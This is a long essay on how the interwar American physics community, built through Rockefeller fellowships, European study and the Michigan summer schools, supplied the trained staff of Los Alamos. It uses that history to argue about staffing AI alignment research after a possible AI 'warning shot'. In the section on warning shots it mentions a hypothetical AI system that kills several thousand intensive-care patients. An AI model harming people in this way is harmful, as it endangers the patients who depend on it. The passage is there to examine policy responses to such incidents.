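# The prewar physics community as the trained workforce behind Los Alamos, and the comparison with AI alignment research

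## Los Alamos and the question of where its staff came from

The Manhattan Project was the United States' secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb. It ran officially from June 1942 to August 1947 and, by the National Park Service's count, employed over 130,000 people. Its weapons laboratory was at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in northern New Mexico. The first scientists arrived in March 1943, and the laboratory set off the first nuclear explosion 28 months later.

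That is less time than a doctorate in physics usually takes. The people who did the skilled work at Los Alamos must have learned most of the physics beforehand, and mostly for reasons unrelated to a bomb. This interests people who work on AI safety because some of them imagine that their own field will one day need a similar surge of staff at short notice.

### What the project's sites did

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits roughly in half, releasing energy and several more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium will not work in a bomb because too little of it is uranium-235, only 0.7 per cent according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history. The two options were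 to separate the uranium-235 from the rest or to make plutonium, an element discovered in 1941, in a nuclear reactor. Both needed expensive and unproven processes, and according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government decided to pursue both. That is typical of a crash program, an urgent project that uses extra money, staff and parallel lines of work to finish sooner.

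The physicist Arthur Compton set up the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, in Chicago in January 1942 to gather research on chain reactions in one place (the name was a cover). Its staff built the first experimental reactor, and many of them then left for other sites. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, they went to the pilot plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, to Hanford and to Los Alamos.

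Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Hanford, in Washington State, were industrial sites. Oak Ridge enriched uranium using three technologies in parallel, and Hanford's reactors made plutonium on a production scale. Neither supplied enough material for a bomb until mid-1945. By then Oak Ridge had about 75,000 inhabitants and Richland, the town that served Hanford, had 15,000, while Los Alamos had 6,000, including families.

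The scientists at Los Alamos had to finish a design before that material arrived. According to Atomic Archive's *Designing the Bomb*, a chapter of the laboratory's own history, they understood the theory in outline at the start but lacked key measurements. They didn't know how much material made a critical mass, or exactly how many neutrons an average fission released. They also lacked adequate measurements of "cross sections". A cross section is the likelihood of a particular nuclear reaction, expressed as the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. These measurements required particle accelerators, so the laboratory borrowed a cyclotron from Harvard, two electrostatic machines from Wisconsin and another accelerator from Illinois. The same history describes the early work as in many ways a continuation of research already under way in a dozen laboratories. If that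 is right, many of the newcomers were doing work similar to what they had done before.

The bomb's design changed halfway through the project. The simplest way to set off a bomb was to fire one piece of material into another inside a gun barrel, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. In 1944 the scientists confirmed that reactor-made plutonium emitted too many stray neutrons for this, because the reaction would begin before the pieces had fully met. They turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to react, and the laboratory reorganised around it that August. Implosion relied on entirely new principles for directing an explosion. Nobody could have trained people for it in advance, so what they had learned earlier had to be general enough to carry over.

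Laboratory personnel rose from 250 in July 1943 to 2,500 in July 1945. Half of the 2,500 were military, mostly soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, the Army unit that assigned men with technical skills to the project. At its largest, the laboratory had about one in fifty of the project's 130,000 workers, though a head count on one date may not be comparable with a total for the whole project. The claim about trained physicists applies to this small part of the project, and most strongly to the few hundred people who came in 1943.

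### From fission to the first test

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| January 1939 | Niels Bohr brings the news to the United States |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt warning of a possible bomb |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the building of a bomb; Compton creates the Met Lab |
| June to September 1942 | The Army takes over; Leslie Groves becomes head of the project on 17 September |
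| November 1942 | Groves approves the Los Alamos site |
| December 1942 | The Chicago reactor sustains a chain reaction |
| March 1943 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and the first scientists arrive in New Mexico |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Sources disagree about when the Army's part began. The National Park Service dates the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that gave the project its name, to 18 June 1942, but the chronology in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives 13 August. The American Institute of Physics' account explains both dates. In June the Army put Colonel James Marshall in charge of building the production plants, and in August it established the District.

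Fifty-one months passed between the discovery of fission and the arrival of the first scientists at Los Alamos, nearly twice as long as the laboratory then took to build a bomb. Some of that time went to useful research, and some was lost to delay. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 blog post that draws lessons from the period for AI safety, describes one example of the delay. British scientists had worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, rather than the tons estimated earlier, but the head of the American uranium committee locked their report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States to press the case in person.

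Physicists acted on a calculation and on the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, not in response to a nuclear accident. The closest thing to a shock was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, six weeks before Roosevelt's approval, but that concerned the war in general.

### Stock and flow

The argument about staffing depends on the difference between the stock of trained people (the number available at one moment) and the flow (the number newly trained each year).

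A hypothetical field has 1,000 people and trains 50 more a year. In an emergency it can reassign 300 of its members at once. If it needs 300 more people than it has, it must wait six years to train them. If training takes five years, spending more on it shortens the wait only slightly. Even if the field doubles its intake on the day of the emergency, it still graduates 50 people a year for the first five years, or 250 in total. It then graduates 100 a year, so the 300th new person arrives after five and a half years instead of six.

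The example is too simple because it leaves out retirements and treats each person as either trained or untrained. Someone from a neighbouring field may need only a few months of extra study, so the usable stock may be larger than the field's own membership. The example also leaves out the other work those 300 people were doing before they were reassigned. According to the Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos*, Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 recruiting around the country and had to win over scientists, many of whom were already deep in other war research.

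In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered the more general question of when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Ord thinks that direct research on a distant danger suffers from "nearsightedness", because people who start early know little about the form the danger will take and may spend a decade on the wrong part of it. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Training and recruitment favour an early start, since a skill acquired early can be used for more years and early recruits can bring in others. So does research that has to proceed in a fixed order of steps, though Ord was least sure of this factor.

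By Ord's reasoning, a field could sensibly postpone much of its direct research while it builds up its workforce. He assumed, based on surveys of the time, that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. A shorter interval weakens the case for postponing research, and it also leaves fewer years to benefit from training.

### Why people concerned with AI cite this history

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A warning shot here means an AI incident serious enough to change minds or policy but short of catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* notes that some writers use the term more broadly, for any event that raises concern about a risk.

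The essayist Gwern has complained that the idea of a warning shot is circular, since an event counts as one only if it convinces people, and people can disagree about whether an event is a warning shot or an easily patched bug. The complaint seems fair. An event could also meet the definition by changing minds even if no one were available to do the work afterwards.

Some people nonetheless expect serious safety work to begin with such an event. *Warning shots*, another post on that forum, describes its writer's former assumption: "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up." *Preparing for a warning shot* gives a reasonable argument for expecting this: pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight look politically infeasible today, and it may take a concrete incident before they can be discussed.

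Doubters often object on political grounds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a winner-take-all race. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares the two positions, and an incident that makes disaster look worse barely changes the incentive to hurry. The exception is an incident severe enough to bring in liability rules or similar measures that change the payoffs. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that the public would interpret the incident correctly. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and faulty firmware at another, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped paying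 attention.

The argument from Los Alamos is that even if the incident happened, everyone understood it, and governments offered whatever money was needed, they would still have to find people to do the work. Crash programs draw on people who trained years earlier.

In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Chris van Merwijk (2022) imagined roughly this situation, with a late project that had a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the top AI scientists. He thought that if the project began in intellectual conditions like those of 2022, even very large sums would not be enough, because too few of those scientists would share an understanding of the problem. He doubted that 40 of them, well funded and highly motivated, could solve it in a few years.

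A commenter on his post added that the theory of the bomb had been much further along in 1942. In the commenter's simplified account, the two missing numbers were the critical mass and the rate at which factories could separate uranium-235. Dividing the critical mass by that rate gave the time to a bomb. Early estimates of the critical mass differed by a factor of ten, which implied anything from one year to ten. Van Merwijk agreed that nobody had a comparably advanced theory of aligned AI.

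Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause and correct the design. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers understand their systems far too poorly to learn from a failure in that way. One of Elmore's commenters uses air crashes to argue nearly the reverse, that safety research can only get so far without real accidents to study and that some of the necessary knowledge will not exist until something has gone wrong. Both views could be right, since an investigation needs a failure to examine and investigators who are already competent.

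Others who invoke the Manhattan Project focus on a different shortage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* compares budgets. It puts the cost of the original at $24 billion in today's money and proposes spending several billion on experimental AI models that companies have no commercial reason to build. *Industrializing a small field* treats recruitment as the bottleneck. It advises offering funding to established researchers in neighbouring subjects, which assumes that many of the trained people the field needs already work outside it.

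The claim to be tested is that a crash program can quickly put trained people to work but cannot quickly train more, so earlier training would limit any mobilisation after an AI incident. Evidence that Los Alamos taught its staff much of what they needed after they arrived would count against this claim. Even if the claim holds for Los Alamos, it might not hold for AI, for instance if machine learning researchers can retrain in months or if AI systems can do much of the research themselves. Having trained people would also not be enough on its own. Fission was discovered in Germany, and by Gosling's account German scientists kept studying it throughout the war, but their government failed to settle on a coherent strategy and they ended the war little closer to a weapon than when it began.

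## How many physicists the United States had by 1941

An estimated 4,600 physicists worked in the United States in the spring of 1941, two years before Los Alamos opened, and about half of them had doctorates, according to the historian Charles Weiner's *Physics in the Great Depression* (1970). Weiner also reports that American universities awarded more than 1,400 physics doctorates between 1931 and 1940, twice as many as in the previous decade. The number of doctorates awarded is much more reliable than the estimate of working physicists.

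### Who counted as a physicist

Weiner took the 4,600 from *Physicists in National Defense*, a mimeographed report of April 1942, and he doesn't explain whom its compilers counted. They had no standard definition of a physicist to follow, and Marsh White wrote in *American Physicists in the current quarter century* in 1956 that physicists had still not agreed on one. The count depends heavily on the definition. The American Institute of Physics had a register of 10,000 professional physicists, from which its staff had removed students, retired people and anyone whose main specialty was in another field, while White roughly guessed that 20,000 people were qualified to do serious work in physics.

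Other counts from around the war are higher than Weiner's. During the defence build-up, Time magazine reported that about 1,500 physicists, one in every four, were working on defence problems, which implies a total of about 6,000. White mentions a study, made with the Army shortly after the war, that covered about 7,000 physicists, though people who entered the field during the war may account for part of the difference. A total between 4,500 and 6,000 seems reasonable for 1941. Degree records can't provide a firmer figure, because reliable counts of bachelor's and master's degrees in physics begin only in 1946.

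Few of these people were women. In a lecture at MIT, the historian David Kaiser (2020) said that women earned about a sixth of bachelor's degrees in physics in the 1930s but only about 4 per cent of doctorates. Given the total number of doctorates that decade, that is fewer than 60 women. Universities were losing most of their female physics graduates before the doctorate, so the country had fewer physicists in 1941 than its available talent would have allowed.

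### Doctorates per year

Universities record each doctorate they award, so the annual counts are reliable. Harmon (1962) published them in *Physics PhD's ... whither ... when?*, using the files of the National Academy of Sciences and its research council.

| Year | Physics doctorates | Year | Physics doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 106 | 1936 | 140 |
| 1931 | 112 | 1937 | 159 |
| 1932 | 115 | 1938 | 154 |
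| 1933 | 136 | 1939 | 156 |
| 1934 | 126 | 1940 | 144 |
| 1935 | 145 | 1941 | 186 |

Harmon's figures add up to 729 doctorates for 1921–30 and 1,387 for 1931–40. The second total is 1.9 times the first, which rounds to Weiner's "double."

In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) found that the annual output of physics doctorates doubled every 13 years on average between 1890 and 1941, but that growth slowed in the Depression. At the pace of 1930–39, annual output would have taken 18 years to double. (Harmon's figures for 1930 and 1939 give a similar result, about 16 years.) At first sight, this slower growth seems to conflict with the decade producing twice as many physicists as the one before it.

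Most of the fast growth had already happened by 1930. Annual output rose from 31 in 1920 to 106 in 1930, so the low numbers of the early 1920s pull that decade's total down. If universities had kept awarding 106 doctorates a year, the 1930s would still have produced 1,060, or 331 more than the 1920s. The actual increase was 658, so about half of it came from expansion completed by 1930 and the other half from growth during the 1930s. Weiner and Kaiser are both correct, because Weiner compares the totals of two decades and Kaiser measures growth within one of them.

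The same records can be used to check Weiner's claim that half the physicists of 1941, or about 2,300 people, had doctorates. Kaiser remarks that in the mid-1950s American universities produced as many physics doctorates in two years as they had from 1861 to 1929. They were producing about 500 a year in the mid-1950s, so the earlier total must have been about 1,000. Adding Harmon's figures for 1930 to 1940 brings it to roughly 2,500. Some of these people had died, retired or left physics by 1941, so Weiner's figure is possible only if very few had done so, or if the count included people with foreign doctorates or doctorates in neighbouring subjects. It is probably somewhat too high.

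It was also a young group. American universities had awarded more than half of all their physics doctorates in the previous ten years.

The United States trained few new physicists each year compared with this stock. In the late 1930s it typically awarded about 155 physics doctorates a year, and at that rate it would have taken 15 years to produce 2,300 people. Even without the wartime collapse in graduate study, the country would have produced only about 360 new doctors of physics, for all employers, in the 28 months that Los Alamos took to build and test a bomb. One year's graduates would not have filled the 250 posts that the laboratory had in July 1943.

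### Who paid for the expansion

Much of the money came from philanthropies that John D. Rockefeller had endowed. When the Rockefeller Foundation began work in 1913, American universities spent far more on teaching than on research, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*. The Foundation was first interested in public health and medical education. Within five years it expanded into the natural sciences because its officers saw that better medical education required better science.

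The trustees doubted that they or their staff knew enough science to judge research proposals. In 1919 they agreed on a compromise in which the Foundation would pay for fellowships and the National Research Council, a body of academics, industrial scientists and officials, would choose the fellows. According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Fellowships in Physics and Chemistry* (1919), the Foundation appropriated $500,000 over five years. Fellows had to have already shown high ability in research, and would do fundamental work at American universities.

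The scheme had six fellows in physics and seven in chemistry in its first year, though its budget had room for more. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Council Offering Fellowships* (1924) lists stipends of $1,800 for single fellows and $2,300 for married ones in the parallel scheme for biology. If physicists received about the same, $100,000 a year would support between 40 and 55 people. Over thirty years the Foundation's money supported more than 1,000 fellows, but that total includes fields other than physics. A later brochure, the National Research Council's *National Research Fellowships*, lists botany and forestry among the eligible fields.

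Even a few dozen physics fellows would have been a large share of a profession that produced 50 to 100 doctorates a year in the mid-1920s. The fellowships also kept new PhDs in research when they might otherwise have taken on heavy teaching loads or left for industry. Oppenheimer was one of the fellows who gathered at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the 1920s.

The larger sums went to university departments. Between 1925 and 1932 the General Education Board, another Rockefeller philanthropy, gave $19 million to develop science departments at selected universities. Neither Weiner nor the historian Daniel Kevles, in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* (1978), separates the share that went to physics. Kevles puts the total at some six times the entire endowment for science in the United States at the turn of the century. Almost two thirds of the money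 went to eight institutions: Caltech, Princeton, Cornell, Vanderbilt, Harvard, Stanford, Rochester and Chicago. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists grants for physics departments of $2.5 million each to Caltech and Chicago, $2 million to Princeton and $1 million to Vanderbilt. These add up to 42 per cent of the $19 million, so I would guess that part of these four grants served other sciences too.

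All eight were private universities. State universities, which depended more on their legislatures, also mattered. Of the three universities that later lent accelerators to Los Alamos, two were state institutions, Wisconsin and Illinois, and only Harvard was on the Board's list.

### The Depression

The economic crash reached the campuses slowly. Weiner places the worst of it in the 1933–34 academic year, though the physicist Samuel Goudsmit had already reported in 1931 that a meeting of the American Physical Society looked "much more like an employment agency than a scientific gathering". Senior professors kept their posts but took salary cuts, which lower prices only partly offset. New PhDs suffered most. Many lived on a series of small fellowships or took assistantships that normally went to graduate students, and others left physics. In May 1933 the chemist Linus Pauling wrote to Goudsmit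 that Caltech was full of its own PhDs and former National Research Fellows hoping for a small stipend.

Jobs with other employers were also scarce. By 1933 General Electric had dismissed about half of its laboratory personnel and AT&T almost 40 per cent. The National Bureau of Standards, the main government employer of physicists, had furloughed more than 300 people, nearly half of its technical staff.

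The annual reports of the physics department at the University of Illinois, which Weiner quotes, show that in 1933–34 the department had half its former operating funds and nothing for new equipment. The following winter it almost closed. Its head, Wheeler Loomis, thought that research would have nearly stopped without the equipment the department had bought in its "three boom years" of 1929–32. Washington University in St Louis had a new physics building but so little money to equip it that the third floor became a children's skating rink.

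The Rockefeller philanthropies also withdrew, only partly because they had less to spend. Warren Weaver, who took over the Foundation's natural sciences program in the early 1930s, argued that American science had come far enough to do without major capital investment and that biology now offered more for human welfare. The Foundation would support physics only where it bore on biological problems. Kevles connects this change with a wider public reaction against science, which many Americans blamed for replacing workers with machines. The number of National Research Council fellowships in all fields fell to 165 by 1933 and to 49 by 1936. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes the policy more favourably, as continued investment in physics with an emphasis on the life sciences, but the fall in fellowships is hard to reconcile with that account.

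Universities kept adding to the stock of trained physicists through the years when hardly anyone was hiring them. Annual doctorates dipped from 136 to 126 in 1934 and reached a new high the next year. Perhaps students who had started before the crash had good reason to finish, and those who might have left had few jobs to go to, but neither Weiner nor Kevles examines why graduate study held up.

The job market for physicists improved gradually after 1935. College enrolments rose, and departments needed young teachers. Industry hired physicists in fields such as communications, metallurgy and aeronautics, and some joined geophysical survey teams in the oil fields, work they had not previously considered. Total American spending on scientific research doubled over the 1930s.

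### Did scarce jobs make recruiting easier?

The Depression may have left a reserve of talented, underemployed physicists whom a wartime laboratory could hire cheaply. The evidence for this comes from the early 1930s. Universities awarded 634 physics doctorates from 1931 to 1935, and many of the recipients went years without a proper post. They might well have welcomed a secure job on a government project, and those without tenure had less to give up by moving.

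Physicists were already scarce, however, by the time Los Alamos needed them. The government was looking for them by November 1940, when the magazine now called Science News ran the headline *U. S. Calls for Physicists Needed in Defense Program* (1940). Time reported that defence research was taking on about 100 recruits a month. According to Time's *Hush Hushed* (1942), the National Academy of Sciences cancelled that year's annual meeting because most members were too busy with war research, and physicists read only 50 papers at an American Physical Society convention where 150 or more were usual. That August, Science News ran the headline *Shortage of Physicists a National Emergency* (1942), several months before Oppenheimer began recruiting in earnest.

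The surplus may have helped the projects that hired in 1940 and 1941, but Weiner and Kevles give no example of a physicist who joined one for lack of a better post. Physics also lost some new PhDs, though nobody seems to have counted them. William Campbell, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned in 1934 that many of the students and researchers whose careers the cuts had interrupted would never return to science. On this evidence, the most important fact about the Depression is that physicists continued to be trained through it. It probably did little to make them easier to hire in 1943.

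### How long the build-up took

Nobody assembled this workforce to build a bomb. The foundations wanted better science and, through it, better medicine. The fellowships followed a war that had drawn attention to the military value of research, but they were for fundamental research at universities. Physicists disagreed about whether anyone could ever use the energy in the nucleus. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea as "moonshine", while Ernest Lawrence, who built cyclotrons at Berkeley, said he had no opinion on whether it was possible but would keep trying. Later in the decade, the hope of atomic power and the medical uses of radioactive isotopes helped nuclear physicists raise money.

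By the time Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, American universities had awarded 1,087 of the decade's 1,387 physics doctorates. Most of the other 300 recipients must have been well into their training. Harmon found that physicists who received doctorates in 1958 had earned their bachelor's degrees an average of seven and a half years earlier. If the interval was similar before the war, the typical physicist who received a doctorate in 1941 had finished college in about 1933.

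According to a National Academies history of postdoctoral education, only a handful of American universities granted PhDs in 1877–78, and they had little more than 400 graduate students in all subjects. Twenty years later, 146 institutions granted them, with 4,392 graduate students. But physics remained a small subject until after the First World War, with only 31 doctorates in 1920. Most of the growth that mattered for 1941 took place between the first fellowships in 1919 and the end of the 1930s. The build-up therefore took an estimated twenty years or so, after some forty years spent establishing graduate schools. Roughly another 100 physicists, who had trained elsewhere, arrived as refugees from Europe.

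Building the prewar physics community took twenty years, without urgency and with a depression in the middle. Postwar growth suggests that a government in a hurry could have done it faster. Kaiser calculates that the annual output of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. Part of that growth was recovery from a wartime low of 43, helped by returning veterans and students who had interrupted their studies. Even so, universities awarded 422 physics doctorates in 1950, more than twice the prewar peak of 186. That increase took about five years from the war's end, with public money and plenty of willing students, which is still twice as long as Los Alamos took to build the bomb.

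## How American physicists learned quantum mechanics and nuclear physics

Quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and smaller particles behave, took its modern form in Europe between 1925 and 1927, and few Americans were ready to teach it. Datta's *Quantum Mechanics as a Stimulus for American Theoretical Physics* quotes the theorist John Van Vleck, who recalled that very few people in the United States understood the quantum physics of the early 1920s, "and then things changed very suddenly". Nuclear physics grew into a large subject only after 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron in Cambridge.

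The theorists at Los Alamos needed both quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, for instance to calculate the cross sections that the laboratory lacked in 1943. Quantum mechanics describes a neutron as a wave. A theorist works out how strongly a nucleus scatters that wave in each direction, squares the result to get the probability that the neutron goes that way, and adds up the probabilities over all directions to get the cross section for scattering. Physicists developed this method, called scattering theory, for electrons and atoms in the late 1920s and later applied it to neutrons.

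### From a fellowship in Europe to students at home

American physicists usually learned quantum mechanics by going where its inventors worked. A young physicist would take a doctorate at home, spend a year or two in Göttingen, Copenhagen, Zurich or Leipzig, often on Rockefeller money, then return to a university post and begin training students.

Edward Condon followed this route closely. In *Edward Condon* (Weiner 1968), he recalls finishing his doctorate in 1926 and going to Göttingen that year on a fellowship from the International Education Board, a Rockefeller philanthropy that paid for study abroad. After returning, he worked for the Bell System for six months, lectured at Columbia and then took a post at Princeton. He and Philip Morse turned their courses into a textbook, *Quantum Mechanics*. Edwin McMillan, who describes his own training in *Edwin McMillan* (Weiner 1972), was one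 of the graduate students who worked with Condon at Princeton. McMillan left in 1932 for a fellowship at Berkeley, stayed to work on cyclotrons, and later joined Los Alamos.

Isidor Rabi took his doctorate at Columbia in 1927 and spent the next two years in Europe, including time in Hamburg, Leipzig and Zurich. Columbia hired him in 1929. His group studied nuclei by sending beams of molecules through magnetic fields. Norman Ramsey, who joined it in the late 1930s, recalled that Rabi had tried to discourage him because the group had already measured the strength of the proton's magnetism to within 10 per cent, and Rabi doubted that anyone could do much better (Hoddeson 1978, *Norman Ramsey*). Within six months the group had invented magnetic resonance, a method accurate to about a thousandth of a per cent. Ramsey finished his research in two years, worked with an accelerator in Washington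 and then on radar, and went to Los Alamos in 1943.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, less typically, took his doctorate in Europe. He graduated from Harvard in 1925, spent a year at Cambridge and completed his doctorate under Max Born in Göttingen in the spring of 1927 (Bethe, 1997, *J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A National Research Council fellowship then took him to Harvard and Caltech. He spent 1928–29 in Leiden and Zurich, where he worked with Wolfgang Pauli. Much of his early research was on collisions between electrons and atoms, so he knew scattering theory almost from its beginning. In 1929 he accepted assistant professorships at both Berkeley and Caltech, and for the next 13 years he divided each academic year between them.

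Robert Serber, who became Oppenheimer's closest collaborator, belonged to the next generation. He earned his doctorate under Van Vleck at Wisconsin in 1934 and was on the staff at Illinois by 1940. By then, about 15 years after the invention of quantum mechanics, Oppenheimer had trained in Europe and had in turn trained Serber.

### The Michigan summer schools

The University of Michigan brought European physicists over to teach Americans who stayed at home. Harrison Randall, who ran the physics department, began inviting summer lecturers in 1923. According to *On the History of Physics at Michigan* (Zorn and Parkinson, 2011), the department had concluded by 1927 that the visitors had helped its own staff and students but attracted little attention elsewhere, and that the theorists had been more useful than the experimenters. People could learn a theory from lectures, but they had to learn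 an experimental technique by using it.

Randall therefore concentrated on theory from 1928. He had already hired Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck, the Dutch physicists who had proposed that electrons spin, and David Dennison, an American who had worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Dennison helped attract lecturers he had met abroad. In the University of Michigan's *It Happened at Michigan*, Dennison explains that the department needed "very frequent contacts" with the best physics, most of which was then in Europe.

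The schools lasted about eight weeks. Some lecturers stayed throughout and others came for a week or two. In a 1930 letter that Weiner quotes, Joseph Mayer, a participant, described a timetable of courses by Enrico Fermi, Paul Ehrenfest and Morse, with three evening discussions a week. Mayer was relieved that Ehrenfest wouldn't let people use "empty mathematical symbols and words" as explanations.

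Accounts differ on how many people attended the Ann Arbor summer symposia. Uhlenbeck, in *Uhlenbeck on the Ann Arbor Summer Symposia*, remembered about 50 participants, while the American Physical Society's *University of Michigan* gives about 100 a year. The department's figures for 1928 to 1934, which Zorn and Parkinson reproduce, average 62 graduate students and 33 guests. The student figure includes Michigan's own students, because it counts everyone enrolled in the department for the summer, so the number of guests is a better guide to how many working physicists came from elsewhere. A newspaper report from the mid-1930s, *Two Michigan Professors To Give Lectures*, gives a similar figure of 38 professors, instructors, fellows and industrial physicists who were in town only for the lectures.

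That was a small number of people, but the field was small too. In the APS account, Jens Zorn estimates that fewer than 500 people really knew quantum mechanics in those years and that a substantial fraction of them attended. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 500, but "a substantial fraction" is believable because the department recorded 234 guest visits in seven years, though some were presumably repeat visits.

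In 1930 Uhlenbeck himself heard Fermi lecture at Ann Arbor on the quantum theory of radiation and understood it properly for the first time. The following summer Pauli lectured there on beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. Identical nuclei emitted electrons with different energies, and some of the energy seemed to vanish. Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle carried it away. Fermi turned this idea into a mathematical theory in 1933. When his paper reached Uhlenbeck early in 1934, Uhlenbeck could follow it immediately because it resembled the radiation theory Fermi had taught him.

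Uhlenbeck and his student Emil Konopinski then changed Fermi's theory to fit the measurements of the time. Better experiments in the 1940s ruled their version out, but Konopinski had become a capable nuclear theorist. In 1942 he joined the small group that Oppenheimer assembled to study bomb design.

The early lectures were mostly about atoms, molecules and radiation, but later ones increasingly covered nuclear physics. The University of Michigan's own history lists lectures by Gregory Breit on nuclear theory and Rabi on nuclear magnetism in 1936, Fermi on beta decay in 1937, Hans Bethe on nuclear physics in 1938 and Eugene Wigner on the nucleus in 1940. The Michigan Daily's *Physics Series Will Be Given This Summer* (1940) announced a program devoted mainly to nuclear studies. American physicists had a public course in nuclear physics each summer until 1941.

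Most of these accounts come from people connected with Michigan, who had reason to think well of the schools, but Serber, a visitor, supports them in *The Early Years*. In 1934 he was travelling from Wisconsin to an eastern university, where he planned to hold a National Research Council fellowship. He stopped at Ann Arbor for a month, heard Oppenheimer lecture and went to Berkeley instead.

### Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley

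When Serber arrived, most of the Council's fellows in theoretical physics were already there. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he said the other two from his year were Edwin Uehling and Fred Brown, who later left physics.

In Serber's account, Oppenheimer's group had eight or ten graduate students and about six postdoctoral fellows. Bethe gives the same numbers, but he quotes Serber elsewhere in his memoir and may have taken them from him. Oppenheimer met everyone once a day in his office. He asked each student how their research was going, while the others listened and commented. In one afternoon they might discuss cosmic rays, astrophysics, electrodynamics and nuclear physics, so students regularly heard about subjects outside their own research. The group also held joint seminars with Felix Bloch's group from Stanford, and many of its members followed Oppenheimer to Pasadena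 each spring.

The arrangement was informal. Edward Gerjuoy, a student in the group's later years, recalled in another Nuclear Museum interview that he asked to work with Oppenheimer and was told to come to the seminar, which by then was weekly. Oppenheimer's lectures were fast and difficult, and almost everyone attended the quantum mechanics course more than once. According to Serber, Oppenheimer's earliest students found him frightening, but he had mellowed after five years of teaching.

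Working closely with experimenters was probably the most useful preparation for Los Alamos. From late 1932 Oppenheimer did calculations to explain measurements by Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley and Charles Lauritsen's at Caltech. In 1935 he and Melba Phillips explained what happened when Lawrence, McMillan and Robert Thornton fired deuterons, each a proton and a neutron bound together, at heavier nuclei. A deuteron could break apart as it arrived, leaving one particle in the nucleus while the other escaped. Oppenheimer's students saw him use theory to interpret results from Lawrence's cyclotron next door.

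Oppenheimer's students also learned his mistakes. For years he believed that the quantum theory of electrons and light must fail at high energies. Cosmic-ray measurements seemed to support him until 1937, when physicists realised that many of the particles they had taken for electrons were something heavier. Bethe writes that Oppenheimer impressed this worry on his students, and Serber thinks it held back Oppenheimer's own work. A field that depends on a few teachers risks spreading their errors, though this one mattered little for fission, which involves lower energies.

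Even at its height, the group could not have produced many physicists. If a doctorate took four or five years, eight or ten students would yield about two graduates a year, little more than 1 per cent of the national total in the late 1930s. Oppenheimer's influence came from how good his students were and from the fellows, who already had doctorates and soon left to teach elsewhere. Bethe claims that most of the best American theorists of that generation trained with Oppenheimer at some stage.

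Several of them later worked at Los Alamos, including Serber, Robert Christy, Philip Morrison, Eldred Nelson and Stanley Frankel. Serber was particularly good at summarising a subject for other people. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he did this first for the Berkeley graduate students and then for newcomers to the Manhattan Project.

### Lawrence's laboratory

At Lawrence's Berkeley Radiation Laboratory, physicists learned to build and run large machines. Its main instrument was the cyclotron, which accelerates charged particles with an electrical push every half-turn while a magnetic field keeps them moving in a widening spiral. A cyclotron needs a large magnet, a good vacuum and a powerful radio transmitter, and one professor with one student would have struggled to supply all three.

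A 1938 photograph, printed with Serber's article, shows 27 members of the scientific staff inside the magnet of an unfinished cyclotron. They include physicists, an engineer and Lawrence's brother John, a physician. At least five of the 27 later worked at Los Alamos: Oppenheimer, Serber, McMillan, Luis Alvarez and Robert Wilson.

McMillan described in an interview how people worked there. He spent most of 1939 and early 1940 designing cyclotrons and getting them running, and fitted his own experiments around that. In one of them, he was trying to identify a radioactive substance that appeared when he bombarded uranium with neutrons. Emilio Segrè analysed its chemistry and wrongly identified it as a rare earth. Philip Abelson, a former Berkeley student who was working on the same problem in Washington, visited in May 1940, and the two men began working on it together.

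McMillan and Abelson took about two weeks to establish that they had found element 93, the first element heavier than uranium. McMillan prepared and irradiated the samples, and Abelson did most of the chemistry. During measurements one read the instrument while the other wrote down the numbers, sometimes through the night because the radioactivity kept decaying. McMillan could use the cyclotron whenever he liked, and nobody had to approve the collaboration. The laboratory was large by prewar standards but still informal enough for two people to change their plans in a day.

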